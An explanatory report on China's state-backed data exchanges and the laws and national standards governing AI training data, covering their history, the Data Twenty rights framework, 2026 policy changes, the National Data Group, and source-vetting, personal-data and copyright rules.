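# China's state-backed data exchanges and the governance of AI training data

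## What a data exchange is and how China came to have dozens

A data exchange is an officially approved marketplace where organisations list, check, sell or register data. Chinese cities and provinces have opened several dozen of them since 2015, usually through firms owned by the local government, and the best known are in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. The goods on offer, called data products, may be datasets, reports, related services such as cleaning or labelling, or interfaces (APIs) that let a buyer's software query a database that stays with the seller.

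TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, looked through the exchanges' websites in August 2021. The Beijing exchange listed 303 hours of English and Chinese speech from mobile phones, and a 20-kilobyte file of companies' licences and penalties. An exchange in Shanxi province offered a collection of adult faces for training AI. The prices of all three were negotiable, while a list of Beijing's Covid testing centres was free. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, told TechNode that an exchange was an "experimental shopping mall for data and data services", whose operator also negotiates with the suppliers.

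Since 2025 the central government has pressed these marketplaces to supply data for training AI models. Whether they affect what Chinese models are trained on is a separate question from what they do for buyers and sellers and how much they trade. An exchange could vet its listings carefully and sell almost nothing, or record billions of yuan in sales of credit reports and traffic statistics without selling to any model developer.

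### Why data is hard to sell

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the basic difficulty of selling information in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), long before there was a data industry. Information costs very little to pass on, so any one buyer can reproduce it and destroy the seller's monopoly. Legal protection helps only in part, because using information tends to reveal it. Buyers also cannot know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have got it for nothing. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, or the buyer's inspection paradox.

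The 303 hours of speech are an example. A firm that builds speech recognition would want to know whether the recordings are clean, how varied the speakers are, and above all whether its system improves after training on them. The sure way to find out is to train on them, but by then the firm already has a copy. A short sample helps, but it may not represent the rest because the seller chooses it.

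Arrow expected buyers in this position to fall back on the average value of similar information they had bought before. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains how this leads to adverse selection. If everyone pays the average price, holders of unusually good information are underpaid and leave the market. The average quality then drops, and buyers pay even less. A trusted third party can break this cycle by holding the payment while it checks the information, but where such intermediaries are scarce, they keep much of the gain. The experimental market in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) avoids the problem by using software buyers, which, unlike people, can inspect information and then reliably forget whatever they don't buy.

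Governments want data to be traded because using it does not wear it out. Jones and Tonetti (2020) argue in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that many firms can use one person's driving data or medical records at the same time, so society may gain a good deal from wide use. But firms may hoard their data for fear that a rival will use it to displace them. Jones and Tonetti would give the property rights to consumers, who would weigh their privacy against the money and sell widely. China has instead chosen rights for the organisations that hold and process data, and state-backed exchanges where data can be traded.

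*China Wants to Put Data to Work as an Economic Resource* (2022), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project that follows Chinese technology policy, explains that a data exchange is meant to let buyers and sellers find each other, lower the cost of each deal, and give them somewhere to settle disputes. China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires an intermediary in a data sale to verify the identity of both sides, have the supplier explain where the data came from, and keep a record of the checks and the deal. The Shanghai exchange went further when it opened. Its review, as Arcesati described it in *China activates data in the national interest* (2022), kept personal information, trade secrets and anything sensitive for national security off the platform, and required a clear statement of what the buyer was allowed to do with each product.

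These checks address a buyer's worry that the data is stolen or illegal to use. They do much less to solve Arrow's problem, since a certificate of lawful origin does not show whether 303 hours of recordings will improve a speech company's software. Query interfaces and privacy-preserving computation come closer to solving it, because the seller never hands over the underlying records. In an example from DigiChina, a bank learns the total a loan applicant owes to other banks without learning the figure for each bank. That suits a credit check, but a developer training a model usually wants the records themselves.

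Arrow thought these difficulties made "a strong case for centralized decision making". China's exchanges are only partly centralised, because the state provides the venue and the vetting but buyer and seller still agree the price and sign the contract.

### The first wave

Liu and Wan, writing for the business outlet TMTPost in January 2023, trace China's data trade back to February 2014, when an industry association in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district started a site for buying and selling rights to use data. The exchange usually called China's first is in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, a poor inland province that had staked its development on data centres. It had national backing and became the model for later ones. According to Ou and Li (2015), in *Global Big Data Exchange center coming to Guiyang*, it opened on 14 April 2015 with 50 million yuan, about $8 million, from five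 companies. On the same day, the internet company Tencent and a Guangdong institute swapped data with the online retailer JD.com and a data-centre firm.

Liu and Wan report that after a biotechnology company paid 16 million yuan for data on drug patents, the Guiyang exchange set a target of 10 billion yuan of trade a day. It soon cut the target to 1 billion a year, and within three years it stopped publishing its volumes. *Better Governance to Unleash the Value of Data* (He and Arcesati, 2023) puts the target at 20 billion yuan and the actual annual volume, as of 2020, at under 5 million. That volume is less than a two-hundredth of even the lowest reported target. The local state-asset authority took over the exchange in 2020, and in 2021 the exchange twice applied for bankruptcy and reorganisation. China Daily (2022) reported that it had completed 121 deals worth about 201 million yuan from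 2015 to late 2022, or about 16 deals a year.

Exchanges elsewhere did worse. More than 20 platforms opened between 2014 and 2017, most of them joint projects of private technology and data companies. In Shandong province, three of the four that opened in 2017 had shut by the time Liu and Wan wrote. An expert they interviewed believed that every exchange from before 2017 except Guiyang's was defunct, and that most had never done any real business. In its survey, TechNode could identify 15 exchanges in August 2021, of which 12 showed some sign of having opened and only four listed datasets for sale.

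He and Arcesati call these early platforms empty shells. They blame unsettled questions about who held rights in data and how to price it, a shortage of outside firms to audit datasets or arbitrate disputes, and the lack of a general law on data security or personal information until 2021. Meanwhile, people bought and sold data in other ways, some of them criminal. In 2017 investigators took away a number of executives of Datatang, a leading supplier of data for AI, over the disclosure of customers' private information. Four years later, Datatang was the source of many of the voice and image datasets that TechNode found on the Beijing exchange.

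### The second wave

The second attempt began with a change of doctrine in October 2019, when a plenary meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee listed data as a factor of production, an economic input like land, labour, capital and technology. In April 2020 the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, turned this into policy with a set of opinions on how markets should allocate such inputs. If data was an input like land, its holders had to be able to sell it, which gave the state a reason to build a market for it. The Data Security Law then committed the state to cultivating a market for data transactions.

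New exchanges followed quickly, this time in rich cities with large digital industries. Beijing's opened in March 2021, Shanghai's in November 2021 and Shenzhen's, officially, in November 2022. Shanghai already had a data-trading company from the first wave, founded in 2016. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), an issue brief by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, lists the 16 largest exchanges, 14 of which date from 2020 or later. Liu and Wan counted 46 state-owned exchanges by December 2022, when the central government issued its framework for data rights and trading. Other counts for roughly the same years run from 15 to more than 30, probably because so many platforms existed only as a plan or had stopped working.

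The newer exchanges differ most clearly from the first wave in their ownership. Private capital paid for most of the early platforms, while the newer ones are led by provincial and city state-asset commissions, which hold local governments' shares in companies. He and Arcesati found that most exchanges were controlled or wholly owned by the state, and a few were joint ventures between state and private firms. Exchanges had on average 50 to 100 million yuan of registered capital, and Shanghai's had 800 million. He and Arcesati connect the change in ownership to Beijing's wish for closer supervision, after years in which private owners had run data markets with little oversight. The newer exchanges handle trades worth billions of yuan a year in some cases, but most data is still traded outside them.

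### Who does what

Two central agencies divide responsibility for data. The National Data Administration (NDA), which opened in 2023 under the government's main economic planning body, promotes the use of data and builds the market for it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates data security, personal information, online content and generative AI services. He and Arcesati write that before 2023, several ministries shared responsibility for the data economy, and about 15 local administrations managed data with little coordination. Exchanges now answer to both the NDA, which wants more data to circulate, and the CAC, which is charged with preventing improper transfers.

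The National Data Administration (NDA) treats exchanges as one of three types of institution in the data market. Its *National Data Work Conference Calls for Accelerated Cultivation of Three Types* (2026), an account of a December 2025 meeting, lists them alongside platform companies, such as industrial-internet and cloud providers, and data service providers, such as labelling firms. It names platform companies as the main driving force. Exchanges explore rules and bring participants together, but their volumes are still small. The conference also warned against assuming that opening an exchange creates a market.

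Local governments run the exchanges through companies they own. Many have also set up separate data companies to turn public data, meaning the records of government departments and public services, into products they can sell. Yicai Global's *Shanghai's Authorized Data Management Agencies Release First Batch* (November 2026) reported that two such institutions in Shanghai had released nearly 300 public data products. These companies supply the products, and an exchange is one of the places where they can sell them.

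China National Data Group, a central state-owned company, opened on 20 October 2026 in Xiong'an, the new city south of Beijing, to speed up the use of data resources and support the country's AI plans, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026). Stokols (2026), in *China's National Data Group 国家数据集团*, interprets the group as an effort to consolidate the scattered local exchanges and provincial data companies, with the NDA setting policy and the group carrying it out. Its general manager was previously a deputy head of the NDA. The central state-asset regulator holds 20 percent of its 30 billion yuan of registered capital, the three state telecom operators hold 15 percent each, and the two power-grid companies hold most of the rest. These companies have a great deal of data themselves. It is too early to say how the group will affect the local exchanges.

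### What AI models need from data

Developers first pretrain a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, by running a vast body of general text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. They then fine-tune it for particular tasks in a shorter stage that uses chosen material, such as worked medical questions, and test it on evaluation data kept out of the training. *数据要素发展报告 (2025 年)* (2025), a yearly report on data as a factor of production from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, sorts training datasets by these stages. Most of the general text is copied automatically from the open web. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judges that leading developers have largely used up that supply, and that the scarce data now sits inside firms and institutions.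 Factories have images, sound and video from machines on their own networks, which they use to diagnose faults. Hospitals hold scans and clinical records, which privacy law protects. Data on how a robot should grip or walk mostly does not exist until somebody moves a robot and records it, and state-funded centres have opened in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Hubei and elsewhere to do this. A developer who wants any of this data has to get it from whoever holds it, by direct contract or through an exchange.

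## What national policy asks the exchanges to do

China's framework for trading data rests on a document that officials call the Data Twenty, after its twenty points. The document, from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, is dated 2 December 2022, and the state news agency Xinhua released it on 19 December. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2023), the next month. Opinions of this kind carry great political authority, but they are not legislation. They assign work to ministries and provinces and set no penalty for companies that ignore them. Much of the Data Twenty consists of instructions to "explore", "encourage" or "promote".

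The document, dated two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, does not mention artificial intelligence. The leadership most wanted new data merchants (firms that process and sell data) in fields such as manufacturing, energy saving, construction and smart cities. Supplying AI developers became an aim later, when ministries added it to a framework meant for industry in general.

### Three rights in place of ownership

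The Data Twenty divide control over data into three rights and leave aside the question of who owns it. A firm may have a right to hold data, a right to process and use it, a right to operate the products made from it (that is, to run a business on them), or any combination of these.

Suppose a logistics firm records the position, load and delivery times of its lorries. It gathered the records lawfully, so it has the right to hold them and to decide who gets access. It then licenses a data processor to process and use them. The processor deletes drivers' names and number plates, corrects faulty positions, and adds the weather and road type for each trip, producing a dataset of two million journeys. Because the processor did this work, it has the right to operate the finished product, which means it may license the dataset to others and keep the income, within the limits of its contract with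 the logistics firm. A company building a route-planning model buys a licence to use the dataset on agreed terms. The logistics firm keeps its original records and, unless it promised exclusivity, can license them to a second processor.

The Data Twenty also guarantee the people and organisations that data comes from, such as drivers, a right to obtain, copy and transfer the data they generate. A firm may collect and use personal information only within the scope the person has authorised, and may not rely on "blanket authorization" or forced consent.

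This arrangement lets several firms earn money from the same records at once, which was the economic reason for wanting data to circulate, but the buyer depends on every earlier link in the chain. If the drivers never agreed to any resale, and the processor's deletions leave them identifiable, the buyer's licence does not fix the problem. The Data Twenty also protect products derived from data by "processing and analysis", but they leave unclear whether a model trained on the dataset is such a product, so the buyer would benefit from a contract that specifies what it may do with the model. 侯 and 施 (2026), legal scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, note in *数据交易所的双重属性及规则建构* that the rights of data sources and processors remain in dispute. They argue that this raises an exchange's costs for vetting, dividing liability and resolving disputes, although an intermediary is supposed to lower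 such costs.

### A tiered market

In the Data Twenty, the leadership accepted data trading both on and off the exchanges. It told officials to "standardize and guide" off-exchange trade and to "cultivate and grow" trade on exchanges. Companies would set the prices of their own data, while the government would guide prices for public data that businesses pay to use.

The plan has several tiers of trading venue. National exchanges would serve the public interest, concentrating on basic services and supervising compliance. Regional exchanges and single-industry platforms would connect to them. The leadership also wanted exchanges to stop acting as data merchants, just as a stock exchange does not trade shares on its own account.

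The exchanges have done some of what national policy asks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that 24 exchanges agreed in May 2024 to align their product names, procedures and security measures. Progress on the top tier, the national exchanges, has been slower, and *我国数据流通服务体系研究* (刘, 韦 and 柳, 2026) still treats them as a future development.

They also argue that it is too early to separate exchanges from data merchants. While the market is immature, they write, existing exchanges should keep both their official functions and their commercial business. Once national exchanges exist, the others would gradually become ordinary data-trading companies. Two of the three authors work for the Shanghai and Jiangsu exchanges, which would keep their commercial income in the meantime. That gives them an interest in the proposal, but it also has a practical basis, because an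 exchange with few sellers may have to find and develop products itself. 侯 and 施 identify a drawback. Futures trading rules forbid a futures exchange to take part in trading, directly or indirectly, but no comparable rule stops a data exchange from competing with the merchants it hosts. Merchants may then hesitate to reveal their products and customers to a government-backed competitor.

### Limits for security and personal data

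The Data Twenty sets several limits that affect access to training data. The leadership asked officials to treat trade in raw data "prudently". The rule is stricter for public data, such as hospital or transport records. The raw records should stay with the body that holds them, and outsiders should get models, verification results or other services based on them. Data that carries no personal information and does not affect public security may circulate more widely. Some of the records that model developers most want, such as hospital scans, are therefore among those the policy most restricts in raw form.

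The leadership also called for a negative list of data that nobody may trade, or that firms may trade only under strict limits. Government agencies may obtain company data in the course of their duties if they respect restrictions on its use. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is more critical of the programme, arguing that collecting and standardising data for trade also makes it easier for the state to use. The provision on agencies' access gives this argument some support, but it does not show how often agencies use the power or whether they do so through the exchanges.

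Binding duties come from legislation, mainly the Data Security Law of 2021. Article 33 requires anyone who provides intermediary services in data trading, whether a state-backed exchange or a private broker, to check the two parties and the data's origin and to keep records. Under Article 47, an intermediary that neglects these duties can be fined up to ten times its illegal gains and can lose its business licence. If a logistics firm sells its records directly to a model developer, Article 33 does not apply because there is no intermediary, but both firms must still meet the law's general data security duties.

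The law also has stricter rules for "important data", meaning information whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public interest. A government plan of January 2025, *关于完善数据流通安全治理更好促进数据要素市场化价值化的实施方案*, requires firms that process data to identify such data and declare it to the authorities, who must then tell the firm, or announce publicly, what they have confirmed as important. The logistics firm may not know whether its data counts as important until an official decides, because one lorry's route reveals little, but millions of routes around ports and military sites might reveal a great deal.

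### The February 2026 opinions

On 3 February 2026 the NDA, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the securities regulator jointly issued opinions on institutions that help data circulate. They took effect the same day, according to Han Kun Law Offices' monthly register of new rules, *新法规目录* (2026). The opinions assign a role to each kind of institution discussed at the NDA's December conference. According to 证券时报's *上半年，数据要素市场干了这几件大事*, an overview in a state-owned financial newspaper, the exchanges are mainly responsible for compliance and price discovery. Circulation platforms provide specialised services along an industrial chain, for example between a carmaker and its parts suppliers. Data merchants develop products.

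Price discovery means finding out what something is worth from many bids and deals. It works well for shares because every share of one class is identical, so buyers and sellers can judge the price of the rest from one sale. Two sets of lorry records may differ in coverage, accuracy and permitted use, so the price of one is little guide to the price of the other. The NDA recognised this difficulty at its December conference, when it said that exchanges must not simply copy the model of standardised commodity exchanges. Its draft for public comment, as reposted by the brokerage Webull, encouraged price disclosure and proposed that exchanges set up procedures for filing contracts. With enough contracts on file, an exchange could at least show a seller the range of prices for roughly similar data.

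The opinions also encourage firms to exchange data for services, orders, models or "application scenarios", and to explore contributing data as capital, according to *China to boost AI-focused data trading* (Cheng, 2026) in China Daily. A hospital might let a developer train on its scans and receive a diagnostic model in return. Both sides may prefer this, since the hospital gets something it can use and the developer saves cash, but the deal produces no price that others can use as a reference.

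Cheng describes trading high-quality datasets for AI as a key priority of the opinions. Institutions that help data circulate are to build such datasets with leading companies in each industrial chain, and to offer AI firms help with gathering and managing data and training models. Around the same time, the NDA's head, Liu Liehong, chaired round-table meetings with Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent and others on the government's wider digital programme. Their attendance shows that the agency consults the largest model developers, but not that any of them plans to buy data on an exchange.

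Tan Tianyi, a researcher at the Guangzhou Data Exchange, interpreted the draft as turning exchanges from trading venues into "market operators" that set rules and build trust, according to *New Policy on Data Circulation Service Institutions Implemented* (2026). As an exchange employee, Tan has reason to expect a large role for exchanges, but in December the NDA warned against overestimating what they contribute to data trading.

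The opinions also call for officials to plan the overall distribution of exchanges, "strictly control" their number, and consolidate them in due course. 证券时报 reports this as a rule that, in principle, no new exchanges will open. The leadership had already asked for strict control of numbers in the Data Twenty. Liu and Wan counted 46 state-owned exchanges in the month that document was issued, while 侯 and 施 cite a count of more than 60 in early 2025. The two counts may use different definitions, but they provide no evidence that the first instruction worked.

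The exchanges' legal basis helps explain why they are hard to consolidate. As 侯 and 施 point out, China has no national licence for data exchanges, and most of them exist by permission of a provincial government. A province that has paid for an exchange and hopes it will attract data companies has little reason to close it just to reduce the number nationally. Many exchanges announced a first deal and have reported little since, so mergers might do the market almost no harm, but the provinces would still need persuading.

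### Registering data rights

The three rights are of little use to a buyer who cannot tell whether the seller has them, so in 2026 the NDA issued trial guidelines for registering data property rights. Huang, Fan and Song, who study data rights at Zhejiang University, date the guidelines to April. They more likely became public in July, since 陈 (2026), in *国家数据局：探索“数据换数据、换订单、换服务”等流通利用模式*, quotes the NDA's spokesperson, Luan Jie, as saying on 6 July that the agency had issued them "recently".

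Under the guidelines, different parties can separately register the rights to hold, use and operate the same data. In the lorry example, the logistics firm could register its right to hold the records, and the processor its right to operate the finished dataset. Both raw and processed data qualify. Huang and colleagues explain that provincial governments nominate the registration bodies, which may be public institutions or companies, and that the central government approves them. A national platform is to link the local bodies, so that a firm registers once and can use the certificate anywhere. According to 证券时报, parties to later trades can rely on the certificate without paying for the same review again, and a firm can use it as evidence when it enters data in its accounts or borrows against that data. The newspaper gave no start date for the platform and described the nationwide network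 as the eventual goal.

Local rules for products on the exchanges give some idea of what examiners look at. 侯 and 施 describe sellers submitting a sample, proof of where the data came from and documents on legal compliance. The exchange then checks the data's origin, its quality and any authorisation to use personal information. The depth of these checks varies, and the Shanghai exchange examines the form of the documents but leaves the substance to outside service providers. Even a thorough check would mainly establish that the seller is allowed to sell the data, so buyers would still face Arrow's problem of judging what it is worth.

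Local pilots began before the national guidelines. By February 2026 Xiamen had issued 83 certificates and helped list nearly 200 data products, with deals worth just over 10 million yuan. The Hangzhou Data Exchange had issued more than 300 certificates by April, some for robotics and other forms of "embodied intelligence". Huang and colleagues call these figures modest for an economy of China's size.

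It is uncertain how much weight a court would give such a certificate. The best evidence comes from a separate scheme, in which the intellectual property administration certifies processed datasets as "data IP". Datatang, the AI data supplier whose recordings appeared on the Beijing exchange, held one of these certificates for a speech corpus of 1,505 hours. Another company copied about 200 hours of it and displayed them on its own website. The lower court considered those hours a trade secret, but the appeal court disagreed because Datatang had already released them publicly under a licence that barred commercial use. The appeal court held that the copying was unfair competition and upheld damages of 100,000 yuan.

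The courts treated Datatang's certificate as initial evidence that it had obtained the data lawfully and had a legitimate interest in it, but not as a property right that would win the case by itself. A court in Nanjing took a similar approach in a dispute over business statistics from Alibaba's shopping platform, where the damages reached 30 million yuan. If judges treat the NDA's certificates the same way, registration will save a rights holder some work in proving its case, but the holder will still need to show that the other side broke an existing law.

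### The National Data Group

The central government added its own company, China National Data Group, in October 2026. Its website lists seven shareholders, including the State Council, the authority that runs the Xiong'an new area, and the telecom and power-grid companies. *新央企国家数据集团成立，它将干这些事* (祝, 2026) reports that state television illustrated the group's task with a city's traffic data, which could help a navigation app predict congestion, a carmaker train self-driving software and retailers choose store sites.

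The National Data Group's chairman, Jian Qin, previously ran the telecom operator China Unicom. Its general manager, Chen Ronghui, came from the National Data Administration and had earlier headed Fujian province's data group (祝 2026, *新央企国家数据集团成立，要解决哪些“老大难”问题*). Fujian founded its group early, and at least eight other provinces and provincial-level cities also have one. The national group repeats this model on a larger scale.

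For AI developers, the most interesting possibility is that the group could buy data for many of them. 人民日报's *国家数据集团成立，有何深意？* (2026), an article in the Party's main newspaper, quotes the economist Sun Yi, who suggests that the group could gather, buy and process data centrally for Chinese models and robots, which would lower training costs. This is a professor's proposal, and no such programme has been announced. The shareholders' own data would also need to be selected. Telephone traffic and power-grid readings could help train models that forecast demand, but they contain little of the expert writing that language models lack.

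Whether the group will overlap with the exchanges depends on which business it chooses. At its December conference the NDA classed local data groups as data service providers, its term for data merchants. By that logic the national group would be a large seller, and perhaps a buyer, on the exchanges. But *全国一体化数据市场建设补上关键一环* (陈, 2026) reports that the group's stated aims also include leading the interconnection of data infrastructure, which resembles the work of a circulation platform. Liang Zhihao, an official in Xiong'an, told 人民日报 that the area would explore data trading with the group. A new marketplace there would be hard to reconcile with the February policy of opening no more exchanges. If the group instead takes over weak local exchanges, it could carry out the mergers that provinces do not want to start.

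### Whether a developer must use an exchange

None of these texts requires an AI developer to buy its data through an exchange. The Data Twenty explicitly allow off-exchange trade, and the Data Security Law regulates intermediaries without requiring anyone to use one. In February the four agencies used words such as "encourage" and "support". The NDA's June 2026 plan for building industry datasets likewise encourages owners to list datasets on exchanges, according to 金融界's *国家数据局：创新行业高质量数据集商业模式* (2026). Separate rules on the content and legality of training data apply whichever seller a developer chooses.

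The pressure to use the exchanges falls mostly on sellers. 侯 and 施 identify three kinds of product that provinces want on the exchanges, based on local rules: good products from data merchants, products useful across regions and industries, and products from state-controlled companies. The government can put pressure on state-controlled companies because it appoints their managers. It has no comparable power over a private developer that would rather deal directly with a hospital or a publisher. 侯 and 施 also think that strict vetting makes exchanges costlier than outside data merchants, at least in the short term, so trade will move onto exchanges only if the government pushes it there.

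Although policy texts are good evidence of what the government wants and which agency has the power to act, they are weaker evidence of what happens afterwards. In 2022 the leadership promised national rules for managing trading venues, but more than three years later 侯 and 施 found that China still had no official definition of a data exchange.

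## What Chinese law requires of AI training data

Developers in China may choose where to buy data, but they are responsible for what they train on. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August and apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. Article 7, as translated in the AI law database AGORA, covers training data. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources and respect other people's intellectual property. They need consent, or another ground in law, to use personal information. They must also take effective measures to improve the quality of the data, including its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity.

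The CAC's stricter draft of April 2023 would have held providers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data sources (Library of Congress, 2023). The final text calls for "effective measures" instead, so a provider that took care but still let in some pirated text is probably better off than it would have been under the draft. The American law firm DWT's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) adds that the agencies deleted a provision on fines for providers that ignore an order to correct violations. The authorities can still punish providers under other laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

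### Filing a service with the CAC

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover an ordinary public chatbot. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, sets the details of the assessment. Its technical document TC260-003 is available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024).

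Under TC260-003, a provider records "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" for each requirement, with evidence. If it fails one, it can describe another measure that achieves the same effect, or a plan to comply later. If the provider carries out the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for the legal part must all sign the report. The provider submits the report with its filing. Once the service is running, Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets inspectors ask for the source, scale and type of the training data and the rules for labelling it.

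A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The GB/T prefix means the standard is recommended, so departing from it does not in itself break the law. But its introduction links it to filing and registration, which gives providers a strong reason to follow it. The drafting organisations listed in CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), include China's national computer emergency response centre, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, but no data exchange.

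### The checks on each source

Both documents require a developer to check every source twice. A source can be a website's domain name, a company that supplies data, or an open-source dataset. Before collecting data from a source, the developer inspects a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. After collection the developer samples again, and if the share is still above 5 percent, it may not train on anything from that source.

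The phrase "illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 types of risk in four groups. Eight mainly concern politics or public order, such as incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image, but they also include obscenity and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringement of intellectual property and disclosure of trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as invasion of privacy. A corpus can therefore fail the 5 percent test because it contains too many pirated books, even if it contains nothing politically objectionable.

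After the source checks, the developer filters all the data using keyword lists, classification models (software that sorts content into categories) and spot checks by people. The remaining data must then pass two tests. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. Software then checks at least 10 percent of all the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass. TC260-003 required these tests, with samples taken from the training data as a whole. GB/T 45654 moved them to an appendix marked "for reference" but applies them separately to text, images, audio and video, so a developer that trains on all four needs four manual samples of 4,000.

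For example, a developer building a legal chatbot might want to buy two million questions and answers from an advice website. The standard sets no sample size at this stage, so the developer chooses to read 1,000 items from the seller's preview. It finds 30 bad ones, mostly passages copied from a published handbook or answers that reveal a client's phone number. Because that is 3 percent of the sample, the developer signs the contract.

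When the full corpus arrives, the developer samples another 1,000 items and finds 57 bad ones. The corpus fails at that 5.7 percent rate, so the developer may not train on any of it, including the roughly 94 percent that is fine. The standard does not provide for cleaning a failed corpus and testing it again. Unless the contract promises a refund, the developer loses the money it paid for the data.

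The two results may differ because the seller chose the preview. This is Arrow's inspection problem, and the second check at least requires the buyer to examine the data it received. The results can also differ by chance. If exactly 5 percent of the corpus is bad, random samples of 1,000 will usually show between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent, so one developer could accept a borderline corpus that another rejects. A larger sample narrows this range but takes longer to read.

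If the second sample had contained only 35 bad items, the developer would have filtered the corpus and added it to its other text. If the combined text came to 50 million documents, it could pass the manual test with up to 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. The software test would cover at least five million documents, and the text could pass with up to 100,000 bad ones.

### The papers for each kind of data

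GB/T 45654 also sets out what records a developer needs for each kind of source and how an assessor, who may be the developer's own employee, should test them.

| Kind of data | What the developer needs | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source datasets | Compliance with the licence, or a separate authorisation | At least 10 percent of the datasets |
| Data the developer collects or produces itself | Collection records, and no data that others have expressly put off limits | At least 1,000 items for time and source, and 100 of these for forbidden material |
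| Purchased data | A valid contract, the seller's commitments on source, quality and safety with supporting papers, and a record that the developer reviewed them | At least 10 percent of the transaction records |
| What users type into the service | Records of the users' authorisation | At least 10 percent of the items, or 1,000 |

Data that others have put off limits includes web pages whose owners tell crawlers to stay away through the robots protocol, a file of instructions for crawlers. A developer may not use a corpus if its seller cannot provide commitments and supporting documents, even if the data is clean.

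TC260-003 also banned the use of information that China's internet rules block. The data section of GB/T 45654 has no such clause, although the content filter would catch much of the same material. Both documents require several sources for each language and data type, and a "reasonable" mix of foreign and domestic data, but neither sets a ratio.

### The companion standards

GB/T 45652-2025, a companion standard on the security of training data, took effect on the same day. It repeats the 5 percent rule and adds rules on tracing data. Each item must carry a label that identifies its origin. For purchased data, the label must name the dataset and the organisation that supplied it. Developers must keep training batches separate and identifiable so that they can trace a problem to its source. The standard also recommends, but does not require, checking for data poisoning, in which an attacker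 plants bad examples to make the model worse or to make it give wrong answers to particular inputs.

One of its rules could make small purchases difficult, because each source must supply at least 1 percent of the data of its type. Code, images, audio, video and each language of text count as separate types. The draft, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), asked only for several different sources. Taken literally, the final rule allows at most 100 sources per type, so a crawl of millions of websites could not comply. If the developer had 500 million documents of Chinese text, the two million legal answers would also fail, because they would make up only 0.4 percent of the total.

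The section on testing instead refers to the share of each *kind* of source. On that reading, all websites would count together, as would all purchases, and a small corpus would cause no difficulty. This second reading is more plausible because the first would rule out the way developers normally build a pretraining set.

For fine-tuning data, the developer must also check that the material suits the training's purpose and look for errors and invented facts. If the developer uses text generated by another AI service, it must record the provider, the version and the date. A third standard, GB/T 45674-2025, sets requirements for the tools, instructions, training and management of annotators, who label data or write model answers. GB/T 45654 already bars anyone from both annotating and reviewing the same task, and requires at least one reviewer to approve every item written to make a model safer.

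### Personal data and copyright

The personal-data tests are much stricter than the general content check because they have no equivalent of its 4 percent tolerance. An assessor draws at least 4,000 items from all the training data and checks whether any contain personal information. Every item that does must have the person's consent or another legal basis. The assessor checks a second sample of the same size for sensitive information, such as health records, which requires each person's separate consent unless the law provides another basis. If one document in 1,000 contained personal information without a legal basis, a sample of 4,000 would include at least one such document about 98 percent of the time.

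Web text is full of names, so developers can realistically meet the test only if legal grounds other than consent cover much of it. The Personal Information Protection Law allows reasonable use of information that people have already made public. The rules do not make clear whether training a commercial model is reasonable use, so a developer that crawls the web depends on an untested interpretation. The law is clearer on hospital records, which are not public. A buyer would need patients' separate consent or data from which nobody can identify them.

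Chinese copyright law lists permitted uses, and AI training is not among them. GB/T 45654 requires developers to name a person responsible for intellectual property, adopt a management strategy and open a channel for complaints. The earlier TC260-003 also required developers to look for the main infringement risks before training and leave out infringing material. GB/T 45654 reduced this to a duty not to infringe, but GB/T 45652 kept the fuller version, so a developer that follows both standards still has to search its data for infringement risks.

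In *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, an article in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin, Lin (2025) lists regulation among the reasons China lacks good training data. He proposes an exemption in intellectual property law and more detailed rules on personal information, within a general policy of being lenient about what goes into a model and strict about what comes out.

Courts have dealt more with AI outputs than with training data. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held the operator of an AI service liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television hero, and awarded the rights holder 10,000 yuan. The rights holder had also asked for the character's images to be removed from the training data. The court refused because the defendant used another company's model and had not trained one itself. The ruling left open whether training a model on copyrighted pictures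 is itself infringement.

The Supreme People's Court has since issued an Opinion on AI. Sofia Yablonskaya, a lawyer at an AI company, explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Opinion makes liability for generative software depend on fault. A claimant must show both harm and a failure in the provider's duty of care. A developer can therefore use records of its checks as evidence in its defence. *China to bolster IP protection in emerging fields including AI* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the national intellectual property plan for 2026 to 2030 promises to refine the rules for algorithms and AI-generated content.

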